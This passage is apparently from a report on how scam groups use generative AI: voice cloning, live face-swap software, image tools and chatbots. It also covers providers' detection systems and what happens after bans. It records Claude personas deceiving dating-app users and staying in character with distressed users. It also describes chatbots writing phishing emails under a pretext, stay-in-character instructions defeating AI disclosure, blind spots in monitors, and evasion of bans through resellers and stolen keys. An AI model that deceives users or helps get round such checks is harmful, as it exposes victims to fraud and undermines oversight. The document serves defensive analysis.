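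Frank on Fraud also states that most of the call centres running romance-investment scams use Haotian AI. Chainalysis traced a little over $4 million into Haotian's cryptocurrency wallets between October 2023 and spring 2026. At the prices 404 Media paid, that would cover about 1,600 annual licences with one custom face each. That is few compared with the hundreds of thousands of people in scam compounds, but most of them only type, and one or two computers might handle all of a compound's video calls. Chainalysis may also have missed some wallets. The revenue is therefore consistent with wide use but does not confirm it.

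Haotian AI doesn't seem to have built its main component. Tom Cross, head of threat research at the security firm GetReal, examined the files and found several common AI libraries and a face-swapping model called inswapper. The company InsightFace published inswapper for research, and free programs such as FaceFusion also include it. InsightFace told 404 Media that it vets its commercial customers and prohibits criminal use, but can't control what anonymous people do with research code once it is public.

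Haotian's customers pay mostly for installation, custom faces and technical support. A group with a competent programmer could do without these, and ChongLuaDao told 404 Media that some compounds use free open-source software or programs they developed themselves. A group without one would lose more if Haotian closed, although it could turn to rivals such as Panda AI, Xiaomi Technology AI and Ark Technology AI. Haotian could in principle cut off any customer, because it creates the custom faces and manages the accounts, but it has no reason to. In April 2026 it was advertising another tool, for getting through the selfie checks that companies use to verify new customers.

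The companies that carry the calls do have an opportunity to intervene. Zoom told 404 Media that it would add a detector that warns participants about synthetic audio or video. However, Charles Fross, who co-wrote a June 2025 study of the widely used detector Xception, said that Xception correctly classified about 89% of ordinary test samples but classified almost all of Haotian's output as genuine. Other detectors may do better, but a call platform can still only interrupt the call or close the account, and the group keeps its software.

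Some frauds use pre-recorded deepfakes, which are easier to make than live ones because the maker can take as long as necessary and discard anything that looks wrong. In December 2023, fake recordings of Singapore's prime minister and his deputy promoted cryptocurrency and other investments. Scammers also used stolen YouTube accounts to stream deepfakes for three days during the Bitcoin2024 conference. According to UNODC, at least 18 people followed a QR code on the screen and together lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Someone could make such a video with a commercial service, but the operator would then have a chance to recognise a head of government.

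### Still images

Scammers need photographs for profiles, for documents, and to show the daily life of an invented persona. An image generator makes a new picture from a written description, and an image editor changes an existing one. A still face swap needs only two photographs, because it puts the face from one onto the body in the other. People can do all of this through a website or a chat app without owning special hardware.

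In some documented cases, the images came from mainstream models. The dating-app studio that Anthropic exposed made its avatars with another company's image-editing model, and the Telegram bot for romance scammers offered a choice of commercial models for profile pictures. A generated face is more useful to a scammer than a stolen photograph because the victim can't find an original owner with a reverse image search. The request also looks harmless. If a user asks for a portrait of a smiling woman on a beach, the company that runs the model has to judge from the account's other activity whether the picture is for a scam.

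Other suppliers serve criminals directly. In July 2025 Haotian AI launched a free Telegram bot for swapping faces in still photographs. Frank on Fraud reported that the bot already had more than 21,000 active members, though some may only have been curious. Chainalysis also found transactions between Haotian's wallets and image-editing vendors. In a separate case, a Ukrainian man pleaded guilty in the United States over OnlyFake, a site that sold fake driving licences and passports.

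Fraud groups have good reason to avoid mainstream services for some purposes. UNODC describes groups in and around the Golden Triangle, where Myanmar, Laos and Thailand meet, that took photographs from people's social media profiles, turned them into explicit images with deepfake software and demanded money. A provider's refusal to make sexual images of real people would only stop this if the group had no other software, and tools that put one person's face on another's body have been free for years.

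Providers can also mark the images they generate. They can attach metadata, a record in the file of which tool made it, or hide a watermark in the pixels that a detector can find but people can't see. Metadata is weaker, because a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Criminals can also forge it. Witts (2026) reports in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* that Eric Huber, who leads a team tracking criminals for TD Bank, demonstrated tools that add fake metadata to images at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The tools are probably meant to make a generated picture look like an ordinary phone photograph.

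Pixel watermarks are harder to remove, but they identify only images from providers that add them. Someone running an open-weight model can leave them out, so a missing watermark doesn't show that an image is real. The target also has to check for one, and a man who receives a photograph from a woman he likes will rarely run it through a detector. The audio watermarks that Consumer Reports recommended have the same problem, since a frightened parent on the telephone has no detector to hand. Image watermarks are more useful to a dating site, which could scan every uploaded picture automatically and look more closely at profiles with generated faces.

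### Bundled tools and the companies behind them

Scam compounds can buy some of their text, voice and image tools together. Huber's talk also covered Editone, an app with built-in voice cloning that suggests replies after a worker loads the victim's profile and an invented persona. Huber stressed that such tools don't automate the scam. Witts quotes him as saying they "help some poor person do the scamming" by producing the most effective replies. Another app Huber showed tracks each victim's progress through the fraud and sets workers a daily number of people to contact, with punishment for those who miss it.

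Witts does not name the models inside Editone, so it is unclear whether any AI company could shut it off. Di Girolamo, a researcher at the nonprofit C4ADS, identified the models in comparable products. Working with the Associated Press, C4ADS interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about the software they had used, then downloaded some of the tools and examined their code. One of them, KT Smart Translation, offered four translation services that ran on large language models, and a role-play chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another, CloudSeven, used more than 20 American, French and Chinese models to report on workers' behaviour. The products C4ADS studied used models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

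This is better evidence of what compounds use than a provider's threat report, because C4ADS started from the scammers rather than from one company's accounts. It also shows that compounds, like the customers of the Telegram romance bot, can use closed models through a vendor's account. Closing that account could interrupt service for every compound that uses the tool, at least until the vendor switched to another model, which would make it far more efficient than closing individual workers' accounts.

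Unlike KT, the suppliers of live face-swapping chose downloaded models, probably in part for speed. A translated message can take a second to arrive from a remote server, but a face on a video call has to move with the performer, which is easier when the software runs on the same computer. A vendor selling openly to scammers would also risk losing its account with any company that ran the model for it, and a downloaded model such as inswapper avoids that risk.

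| | Source material | Equipment | Documented suppliers | How much a model provider could monitor or ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | Seconds of recorded speech | A browser for commercial services | Subscription services that let testers clone voices; vendors to fraud groups | Unknown, perhaps a substantial part for small-scale scams |
| Live face swaps | Three to eight photographs and a performer with a similar face | A gaming PC | Haotian AI and its rivals; free software | Very little |
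| Still images | A description, or one or two photographs | A phone or browser | Commercial image models; Telegram bots; sellers of fake documents | Some, mainly profile pictures and other innocuous requests |

The entry for voices is the least certain. Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America showed that the subscription services were easy to misuse, and fraud groups can also buy voice tools in the vendors' packages, but neither fact establishes how many cloned voices come from each source. ElevenLabs and its competitors could help settle this by publishing how many of the accounts they ban for fraud belong to organised groups. If the number were large, effective consent checks would be far more valuable than they now appear.

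## How much does generative AI add to organised fraud?

Scam workers use generative AI every day, and in small trials it has built trust and written phishing emails at least as well as human operators. How much extra money AI brings in is uncertain, because those trials measured trust, clicks and app installations rather than financial losses, and the official loss figures don't separate AI's contribution from everything else a fraud group does.

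The amount generative AI adds to a group's fraud, its uplift, limits what any safeguard can achieve, because a group that can go back to working without AI can't lose more than that in the long run. Uplift includes savings as well as extra takings, so a model that replaces paid translators counts even if victims send no more money. The loss from a ban can be larger for a short time, for instance if a compound has got rid of its translators and needs weeks to replace them.

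### What scam workers gain from ChatGPT

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Thirty mentioned reaching it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Three former forced labourers in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* also describe using ChatGPT routinely.

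Unlike OpenAI's threat reports, these interviews did not start from ChatGPT accounts. But Gressel and colleagues found their interviewees largely through charities and survivor networks, so 34 out of 34 does not mean that every compound uses it.

Workers mostly had ChatGPT translate, polish their wording, or draft a reply from a pasted conversation. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described more ambitious uses, such as one worker running several chats at once with a model drafting all the replies. Running parallel chats probably adds more to fraud than the common uses do, because it lets each worker handle more victims rather than only improving each message. No interviewee described a model running the whole trust-building stage. Claude was doing something close to that for the dating-app studio by April 2026, so the technology now allows it, but it is unclear whether the compounds use models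 this way.

### A week of chatting with a human and a model

To test whether a model could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two strangers, one of whom was an AI agent. They asked the volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. They told them the study was about how people form relationships online and did not reveal that one partner was an AI. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and most of the remaining 22 came from a university community.

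The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training in tactics from scam playbooks. The agent had a similar persona and followed the same general plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its messages, GPT-4o summarised each day's chat so the agent could refer back to it, and other software made the timing and spelling look human.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) installed it for the agent and about four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also gave the agent a higher overall trust score (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be rare if they trusted both partners equally). The agent's lead was clearest in emotional trust, while its lead in reliability could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

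The percentages make the app result look stronger than it is. The gap is about six people, which would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in an exact paired test only if everyone who installed the human's app had also installed the agent's. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other.

The choice of human partners matters more for estimating uplift. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, so the agent's lead over a compound's staff would probably be smaller. Those staff also already have ChatGPT to help them. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably do better. The volunteers were also likely to be more digitally literate than most targets. The trial is decent evidence that a model can replace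 a briefly trained operator, but a volunteer's willingness to install a free app is weak evidence of how much money a victim would send.

The agent did all this with the commercial models' ordinary safeguards in place. Developers train these models to disclose that they are AI, but a single instruction to stay in character overrode that training. The researchers put five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, 20 times each. None of the answers disclosed that they came from an AI.

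They then tested three classifiers that developers can add to their own products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective. Ethics rules prevented them from sending real victims' chats to these services, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-scam conversations, and experts reviewed 40% of them. Perspective flagged 1.6% of the conversations, Llama Guard 2% and OpenAI's tool 18.8%, but every flag was a false alarm, such as a friendly joke marked as harassment. Llama Guard did flag 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The tools checked one message at a time, so the test does not cover providers' monitoring of whole accounts on their own services. But refusals and message filters would have removed almost none of whatever the models added in the WhatsApp trial.

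### Phishing emails and cloned voices

How much AI adds also depends on who would otherwise write the group's emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), emails written by AI without human help had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group of emails. A fraud group with skilled writers would therefore save time and money by using AI but get no more clicks. A group whose emails were no better than the controls could get more than four times as many clicks.

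In September 2025 Reuters published a test on 108 older Americans, run with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard. Reporters asked six chatbots for scam emails. The chatbots mostly refused openly fraudulent requests but complied when given a simple pretext. The reporters received several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work, which came from five of the chatbots. Each volunteer received one to three of these, according to the researchers' own account, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025). About 11% of the volunteers, or roughly 12 people, clicked.

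Reuters compared this with a figure from the security firm Proofpoint, whose clients had sent millions of test scam emails to their own employees and fooled them with 5.8%. The comparison doesn't show how much AI adds, because Proofpoint's figure counts emails while the trial's counts people, and both the recipients and the emails were different. The trial included no emails written by humans, so it shows that chatbots can write emails that fool some older people, but not that these fool more people than a scammer's own emails would. It also measured clicks on a link, which is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

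Both trials concern text. INTERPOL (2026) warned in an October campaign that scams using deepfaked voices and faces increasingly target private citizens. The warning doesn't show how many more people pay these scammers than would have paid an impostor using his own voice.

### The FBI's $893 million

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) appears to measure AI's contribution directly. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. The complaints were 2.2% of all those received, and the losses were 4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Distress calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million.

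A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence, so one about a fake "AI trading" platform would count even if the scammers had written every message by hand. A complaint from someone who unknowingly spent two months talking to a model would not. The FBI points out that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, and PPC Land's *ai linked fraud costs americans 893 million fbi reports for 2025* concludes that the label almost certainly undercounts AI's involvement. That is probably right if involvement means that the scammers used AI at some point. But AI may have caused less than $893 million in losses, because a scammer who had ChatGPT correct his grammar might have taken the same money without it.

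Comparing average losses is not a reliable way to measure how much AI adds to fraud. AI-related complaints average about $145,000 in investment fraud, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints, but about $30,400 in romance fraud, compared with $40,100 for all romance complaints. If these differences measured AI's effect, AI would increase losses by 22% in investment fraud and reduce them by about a quarter in romance fraud. The victims who mention AI probably differ from other victims in ways unrelated to its effect.

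Claims that AI makes fraud more profitable need caution when they are based on blockchain data. Firms such as Chainalysis can see which scammers' cryptocurrency wallets pay AI vendors and compare their income with that of other scam wallets. But a group that can spend $2,000 on a face-swapping licence was probably doing well already, and may have better staff and more ways to launder money. To isolate the effect of AI, a firm would need to track the same groups' income before and after they started buying AI tools, and compare it with that of similar groups that never bought them.

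### Cheap labour, wary victims and cashing out

Even a very persuasive model adds little if something else limits the group's income. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed named cost as the main barrier to further automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. Compounds also recover some of what they spend on workers through inflated charges, which one insider said included a bill for "breathing seaside air". Gressel and colleagues expect both cheaper models and more police raids to push compounds towards automation.

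A compound also needs targets who have money and will hand it over. Workers drop people with limited means or persistent doubts early on, so twice as many messages may not produce twice as many victims. Warnings can also remove some of the remaining targets. PPC Land reports that an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and saved them an estimated $226 million. Of these victims, 78% had not realised they were being defrauded, which suggests that wariness limits a group much less once it has gained someone's trust. Senior staff then take over, because insiders considered taking the money too critical to leave to software, and these staff can also handle only a limited number of victims at once.

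The money then has to reach the group. Scammers move it through cryptocurrency or through mule accounts, which are bank accounts that other people open or lend to receive stolen money and pass it on. Banks can close these accounts or freeze transfers. In 2025 the FBI and banks tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million, or 58%. The frozen money equalled only about 3% of all reported losses, so freezing probably matters most when victims report the fraud quickly.

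Sundriyal and colleagues found that posts about laundering on the Dread forum drew more replies than posts about any other stage of fraud, with a median of four, which they attribute to the complexity of laundering. AI came up in only five of the 11,231 posts and comments in the laundering community, or 0.04%, compared with 1.04% in the hacking community. Launderers may prefer to discuss their tools in private, but these posts offer little evidence that AI has made cashing out easier.

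### When AI doubles the messages but not the cash-out

Without AI, a hypothetical group sends 20,000 opening messages a week. Victims send it $80,000 a week, an average of $4 per message, and its mule accounts can move $100,000 a week. With AI, the same staff send twice as many messages, with the same response rate.

| | Messages a week | Victims would send | Accounts can move | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
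| No AI | 20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| With AI | 40,000 | $160,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| With AI, after a safeguard cuts messages by a quarter | 30,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| With AI, after banks close half the accounts | 40,000 | $160,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| No AI, after banks close half the accounts | 20,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Doubling the messages raises takings by only 25%. A complete and permanent loss of AI would therefore reduce the group's takings by $20,000 a week. A safeguard that blocked a quarter of its messages would not reduce takings, because they fall only when the group sends fewer than 25,000 messages. If banks closed half the accounts, takings would halve and AI would no longer add to them.

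AI could still save the group money on staff. The group needs only 25,000 messages to fill its accounts, and each worker can now send twice as many as before, so about 63% of the original workforce would be enough. The saving is smaller when wages are lower.

The example assumes that AI does not increase the group's cash-out capacity, which may not remain true. The FBI defines romance and employment fraud to include tricking people into laundering money, and a group that can use a model to persuade a lonely person to invest can presumably use it to persuade one to lend a bank account. Haotian AI's tool for getting through selfie checks could also help a group open accounts under false names. If AI raised this group's cash-out capacity to $160,000 a week, the uplift from AI would rise from $20,000 to $80,000, and a ban would cost the group four times as much if it had no good substitute.

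## How do providers detect fraud, and what do they miss?

A provider must find a fraud group before a ban can remove the advantage the group gains from AI. Providers find groups mainly by looking for patterns across many conversations and accounts, because most of what a scammer types into a chatbot looks like ordinary use. They can catch groups that are careless or that another company has already noticed. How many others they miss is not publicly known.

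### From refusal to investigation

A model can refuse a harmful request only if the request reveals its purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer whose openly malicious requests ChatGPT had refused. The developer then asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Scammers can avoid refusals more easily, because they can use a translated love letter as it is.

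Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that run alongside the model. These are also Claude models, each set up to detect a particular kind of harm, and several can run during one conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers too, along with blocklists, user reports and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 also described an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can cut off repeat offenders. Warnings help people who broke the rules by accident, but fraud groups can also use them to learn which requests to avoid.

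Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic or the user's task. The software converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, placing similar meanings close together, and groups neighbouring conversations into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary of each cluster for analysts to browse. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, 10 million would cost about $5,000, so expense is not much of an obstacle.

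Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also found a cluster in which many accounts had used an identical, complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and it exposed resellers. None of these cases is organised fraud, but a scam compound whose workers all paste in the same playbook should produce a similar pattern.

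Clio compares many users, whereas hierarchical summarisation examines one user in depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, introduced the method in February 2025 to monitor the use of Claude's ability to operate a computer. In the paper's example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website, and only the pattern of requests shows whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

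A model writes a short summary of each exchange, including the user's apparent intent. It then reads up to several hundred summaries together, reports on the user's overall activity and rates the potential harm. The report cites particular exchanges so that a human reviewer can check it against the originals. When Anthropic staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to use. Those figures don't measure how much misuse the method finds.

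Investigators can also connect accounts through shared internet addresses, emails or payment details. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an account registered with a randomly generated email address. The account's logins came through proxies (servers that relay traffic and hide where it came from) that a banned account farm had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. Anthropic was investigating virus research, but the same check works for fraud because it doesn't depend on what anyone typed.

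People usually decide whether to ban an account. OpenAI said in its 2024 report that staff typically review violations that could end an account, and that its investigators search specifically for scams. Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on a Clio cluster, at least in 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the company's investigators as a safety net for harms that standard detection misses.

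Investigators sometimes need a tip to know where to look, as in the Poipet case, which began with a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging company can learn from users' complaints that an account is bothering strangers, and OpenAI can then check whether the people behind it use ChatGPT. OpenAI and Meta, WhatsApp's owner, exchanged information about scammers in 2025, and that December the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2025) announced OpenAI as a member. However, such tips usually arrive after the group has contacted its targets.

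### Why a single message reveals so little

OpenAI describes a grey zone of requests that could be innocent or abusive. Translation, its leading example, is also what scammers want most. In 2025 Anthropic banned a recruitment fraudster who posed as a hiring manager to job seekers in Eastern Europe. The fraudster pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite it as a native speaker would. Honest people who work in a second language make the same request every day. Flirtation is no easier to judge, because a scammer's compliment reads like anyone else's. A message asking a customer to upload a deposit receipt is fraudulent only if the trading platform is fake, which the model usually can't determine.

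Several requests together can reveal more than a single request. People running a Nigerian investment scam asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with advertisements, how to hide their location and how to avoid social media platforms' restrictions. A small business owner might ask the first question and a privacy-conscious traveller the second, but few honest users would ask all three.

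Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They had a separate model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal details. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and conversations about choosing a profile picture.

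The 2024 classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's rules prohibited such translations, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Their performance was assessed by another model, and the content was not fraud. But scammers rely heavily on translation and role-play, and the message filters that Gressel and colleagues tested caught none of the simulated romance scams in their study.

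### Why Claude went along with the dating apps

A provider may see little of a fraud even when its model carries out most of it. The dating-app studio GTG-15001 used Claude personas that sent millions of messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, in which users knowingly chat with an artificial character, and Claude answered in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. None of those exchanges showed the deception or how the studio charged for messages.

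The studio told Claude never to disclose that a persona was automated. This instruction was suspicious but not conclusive, because the makers of a legitimate companion app might also want their characters to stay in role. But the studio's advertising promised real people. To discover this, Anthropic would have had to connect the requests to the apps and look at how the studio was selling them.

In a small number of the sampled exchanges, Claude had enough information to identify the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but it still answered in character. A monitor that collected such passages could have alerted an investigator. At a hypothetical rate of 1 in 10,000, the studio's 2.36 million messages would have included 236 of them in two weeks.

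Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often catches accounts like the studio's, because most of them were connected to Chinese proxy networks. How the studio bought access therefore probably exposed it more than anything its personas wrote. A similar business in a country Anthropic serves, paying with its own card, would not have stood out in this way.

### Rare fraud and frequent false alarms

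Even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is fraudulent, or 1,000 out of 10 million. A classifier that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations will raise 900 correct alarms and 99,990 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations will be fraudulent. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged conversation, checking them all will take about 8,400 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier would have to flag only about 1 in 11,000 innocent conversations while still catching 90% of the fraud.

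The provider can do much better by adding up the evidence on each account. Say the same conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and scammers control 50 of those accounts and use them only for fraud. The provider reviews only accounts with at least five flags. If errors are independent, so that one false alarm doesn't make another on the same account more likely, an innocent account has about a 1 in 730,000 chance of getting five or more. Reviewers would then see practically all the fraudulent accounts and, on average, less than one innocent account.

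It is far too generous to assume that false alarms are independent. Someone who runs Dungeons & Dragons games will describe monsters every week, and a classifier that misreads the first description will probably misread the next. Suppose the classifier flags half the conversations of 1 in 200 innocent accounts, such as those of translators, dating coaches and crime novelists. The overall false-alarm rate can still be 1% if the rate for everyone else is slightly lower, but about 2,485 innocent accounts will then collect five flags.

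| What triggers a review | Fraud found | Innocent use flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged conversation | 900 of 1,000 conversations | 99,990 conversations | 0.9% |
| Five flags on an account, if errors are independent | 50 of 50 accounts | Fewer than 1 account | About 99% |
| Five flags on an account, if some users are flagged repeatedly | 50 of 50 accounts | About 2,485 accounts | 2% |

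Pooling still helps in the last case, because reviewers have about 2,500 accounts to check instead of 100,000 conversations, and can read 20 conversations before deciding on each account. But a provider that banned every account with five flags would ban about 50 innocent users for each scammer.

Misses also recur in the same accounts. If the classifier misses 10% of the fraud because it never detects what five of the 50 fraudulent accounts are doing, no threshold will catch those five. GTG-15001 was probably such a case, since reading more of the same exchanges would not have exposed the deception.

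A group can also divide its 1,000 conversations among 250 accounts, so that each account has only four and can't reach five flags. The provider then has to work out which accounts belong together before it can add up the evidence. Resellers make this harder, because a single account may carry the traffic of a scammer and a dozen unrelated customers.

### What closer monitoring would cost

A provider can pool only the data it keeps, and under a zero-data-retention contract it agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Companies that handle confidential information have good reason to want such contracts. The provider can in principle still screen each request as it arrives, but an investigator who receives a tip can't go back and read earlier conversations. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with these contracts even from the Clio runs that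 Anthropic used for safety investigations. Those runs also covered only part of the traffic that reached Anthropic directly through its API.

Anthropic exposed an AI platform for life scientists that used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. The platform's developers also used Claude outside that service, which left records for investigators to find. Anthropic concluded that offering its models safely for advanced biology requires some data retention, as well as information about users' accounts and institutions. No comparable fraud case is public, perhaps because no fraud group has tried this, or perhaps because those that did were not detected. A scam compound would be unlikely to get a zero-retention contract itself, but it could buy a translation tool from a vendor that had one.

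Retention and monitoring also affect users who are not committing fraud. A monitor built to find romance scams, for example, would also have to examine many conversations about real relationships. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the software discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, and a model removes summaries that contain private details. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the remaining clusters. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches these two protections off because it needs to identify accounts, and it restricts the results to a small number of staff. The protections may also be imperfect, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

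Wrongful bans are easier to count than lost privacy. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of all kinds between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true share of wrongful bans is probably higher than 0.4%, because some innocent users won't have appealed, and lower than 11%, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Even 0.4% is tens of thousands of accounts, and a small business that depends on Claude may lose customers while it waits for a decision.

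### OpenAI's three-to-one estimate

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. This estimate is hard to interpret, partly because the company has described it in different ways. The threat report compares uses, while OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* says that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer. Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI investigator, compared interactions in a talk reported in *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025). The ratio depends on the unit because one person may ask a single question about a suspicious text, while a scammer may translate hundreds of messages a day.

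According to the newsletter, users also send around 15 million scam-checking messages a month. If the ratio applies to messages, scammers send about 5 million. But OpenAI can identify someone who asks "Is this a scam?" much more easily than a scammer who asks for a translation. If it recognises only half of the fraudulent messages, the true ratio is 1.5 to one. The reported ratio would therefore appear to improve if a provider detected less of the fraud on its service.

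The ratio also does not measure benefit against harm, since a check may save someone's savings or only confirm that an obvious scam is a scam. Stubbs argued in the same talk that giving everyone an easy way to check for scams will prevent far more harm than banning scammers. He may be right, since a person who recognises a scam is protected whichever model the scammer used. But a check helps only people who are already suspicious, and most of the cryptocurrency fraud victims the FBI contacted in 2025 had not realised anything was wrong. In a September 2025 survey that OpenAI cites, 36% of American adults had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older adults had.

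Detection is also harder because people paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT to check whether they are scams. A classifier that looks for scam scripts will therefore flag potential victims along with scammers. If there really were three such checks for every fraudulent use, and the classifier flagged both equally often, three in four flags would be for people trying to protect themselves.

### The missing miss rate

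No provider appears to have published the share of fraud it misses. Sumers and colleagues measured precision (the share of flagged users who were really breaking the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breakers the system flagged), but released neither figure. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and possible error rates, but it gives no miss rate for fraud. It reports a 42% improvement on an internal test, but this is for a moderation tool that covers categories such as harassment and violence. Neither OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* nor Anthropic's overview of its own EU report gives an error rate.

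Providers struggle to measure what share of fraud they miss, because they would have to know about the fraud they did not find. Checking a random sample of conversations would be slow. If 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent, reviewers would have to read about a million to come across 100 fraudulent ones, and many of those would look innocent.

Tips from other companies offer a more practical way to estimate how much fraud a provider misses. Suppose WhatsApp identified 100 scam operations that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already found 60 of them. OpenAI's miss rate for that group would be 40%. Its miss rate for fraud in general might be higher, since operations that WhatsApp notices may also be easier for OpenAI to find. Providers already receive such tips, so they could start recording now how many of the reported operations they had already found.

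Regulators may be able to ask providers for their miss rates. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, giving OpenAI four months to meet additional duties, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risk that its service spreads illegal content, and the Commission gains powers to investigate how the service works. The duties the Gazette lists do not include publishing a miss rate.

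## What happens after a provider bans the accounts?

A banned customer can regain access to the same model within days, and a group with steady income can probably afford to replace closed accounts one at a time. Bans hurt a group more when they close all its accounts at once, or push it towards sellers who deliver a worse model than it paid for. The evidence that customers return this quickly comes from other kinds of users, because no provider appears to have published a follow-up of a fraud group it banned.

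### What the group loses and what it keeps

When a provider bans a fraud group's account, the group loses access to any conversations and instructions saved in it. To return unnoticed, the group needs a new identity, new payment details and perhaps a new device, because the provider can recognise the old ones.

The group keeps its staff, scripts, victim lists and any finished software, such as a card shop that Claude helped to write. It can also still contact victims through WhatsApp or Telegram.

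Losing the work saved in banned accounts matters little to a group that has copies. Anthropic found influence operations that kept their instructions in text files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Similarly, a scam compound with a written playbook could paste it into another company's model the same day.

### Ways back to a model

The simplest response to a ban is to open more accounts with the same provider. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, used 273 accounts in ten days to collect Claude's reasoning for training its own models.

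A group can also go to another provider. In 2024 OpenAI banned an influence operation that it called A2Z, and a year later it linked the same operator to an operation that Anthropic had found on Claude. Weaker safeguards elsewhere can encourage a group to switch. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an earlier Claude model and another American company's best model, both of which they thought were less well protected. A group can also run an open-weight model, which has different drawbacks.

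Some criminals use stolen API keys. A key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and anyone who has it can send requests at that customer's expense. The requests appear to come from the customer, so the provider can't recognise a banned group by its payment details. Companies sometimes expose their keys by accident in public code or phone apps. Anthropic reports that criminals search for these keys, then use them or sell them to resellers. Microsoft has sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139, which exploited stolen keys.

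Resellers are the best documented route to AI models for a business that deceived the public, since they supplied most of the dating-app studio's access to Claude. These resellers break the providers' rules. *KeyPooling* (2026), a paper on such resellers, notes that OpenAI prohibits customers from reselling accounts or API keys and that Anthropic restricts resale of its services.

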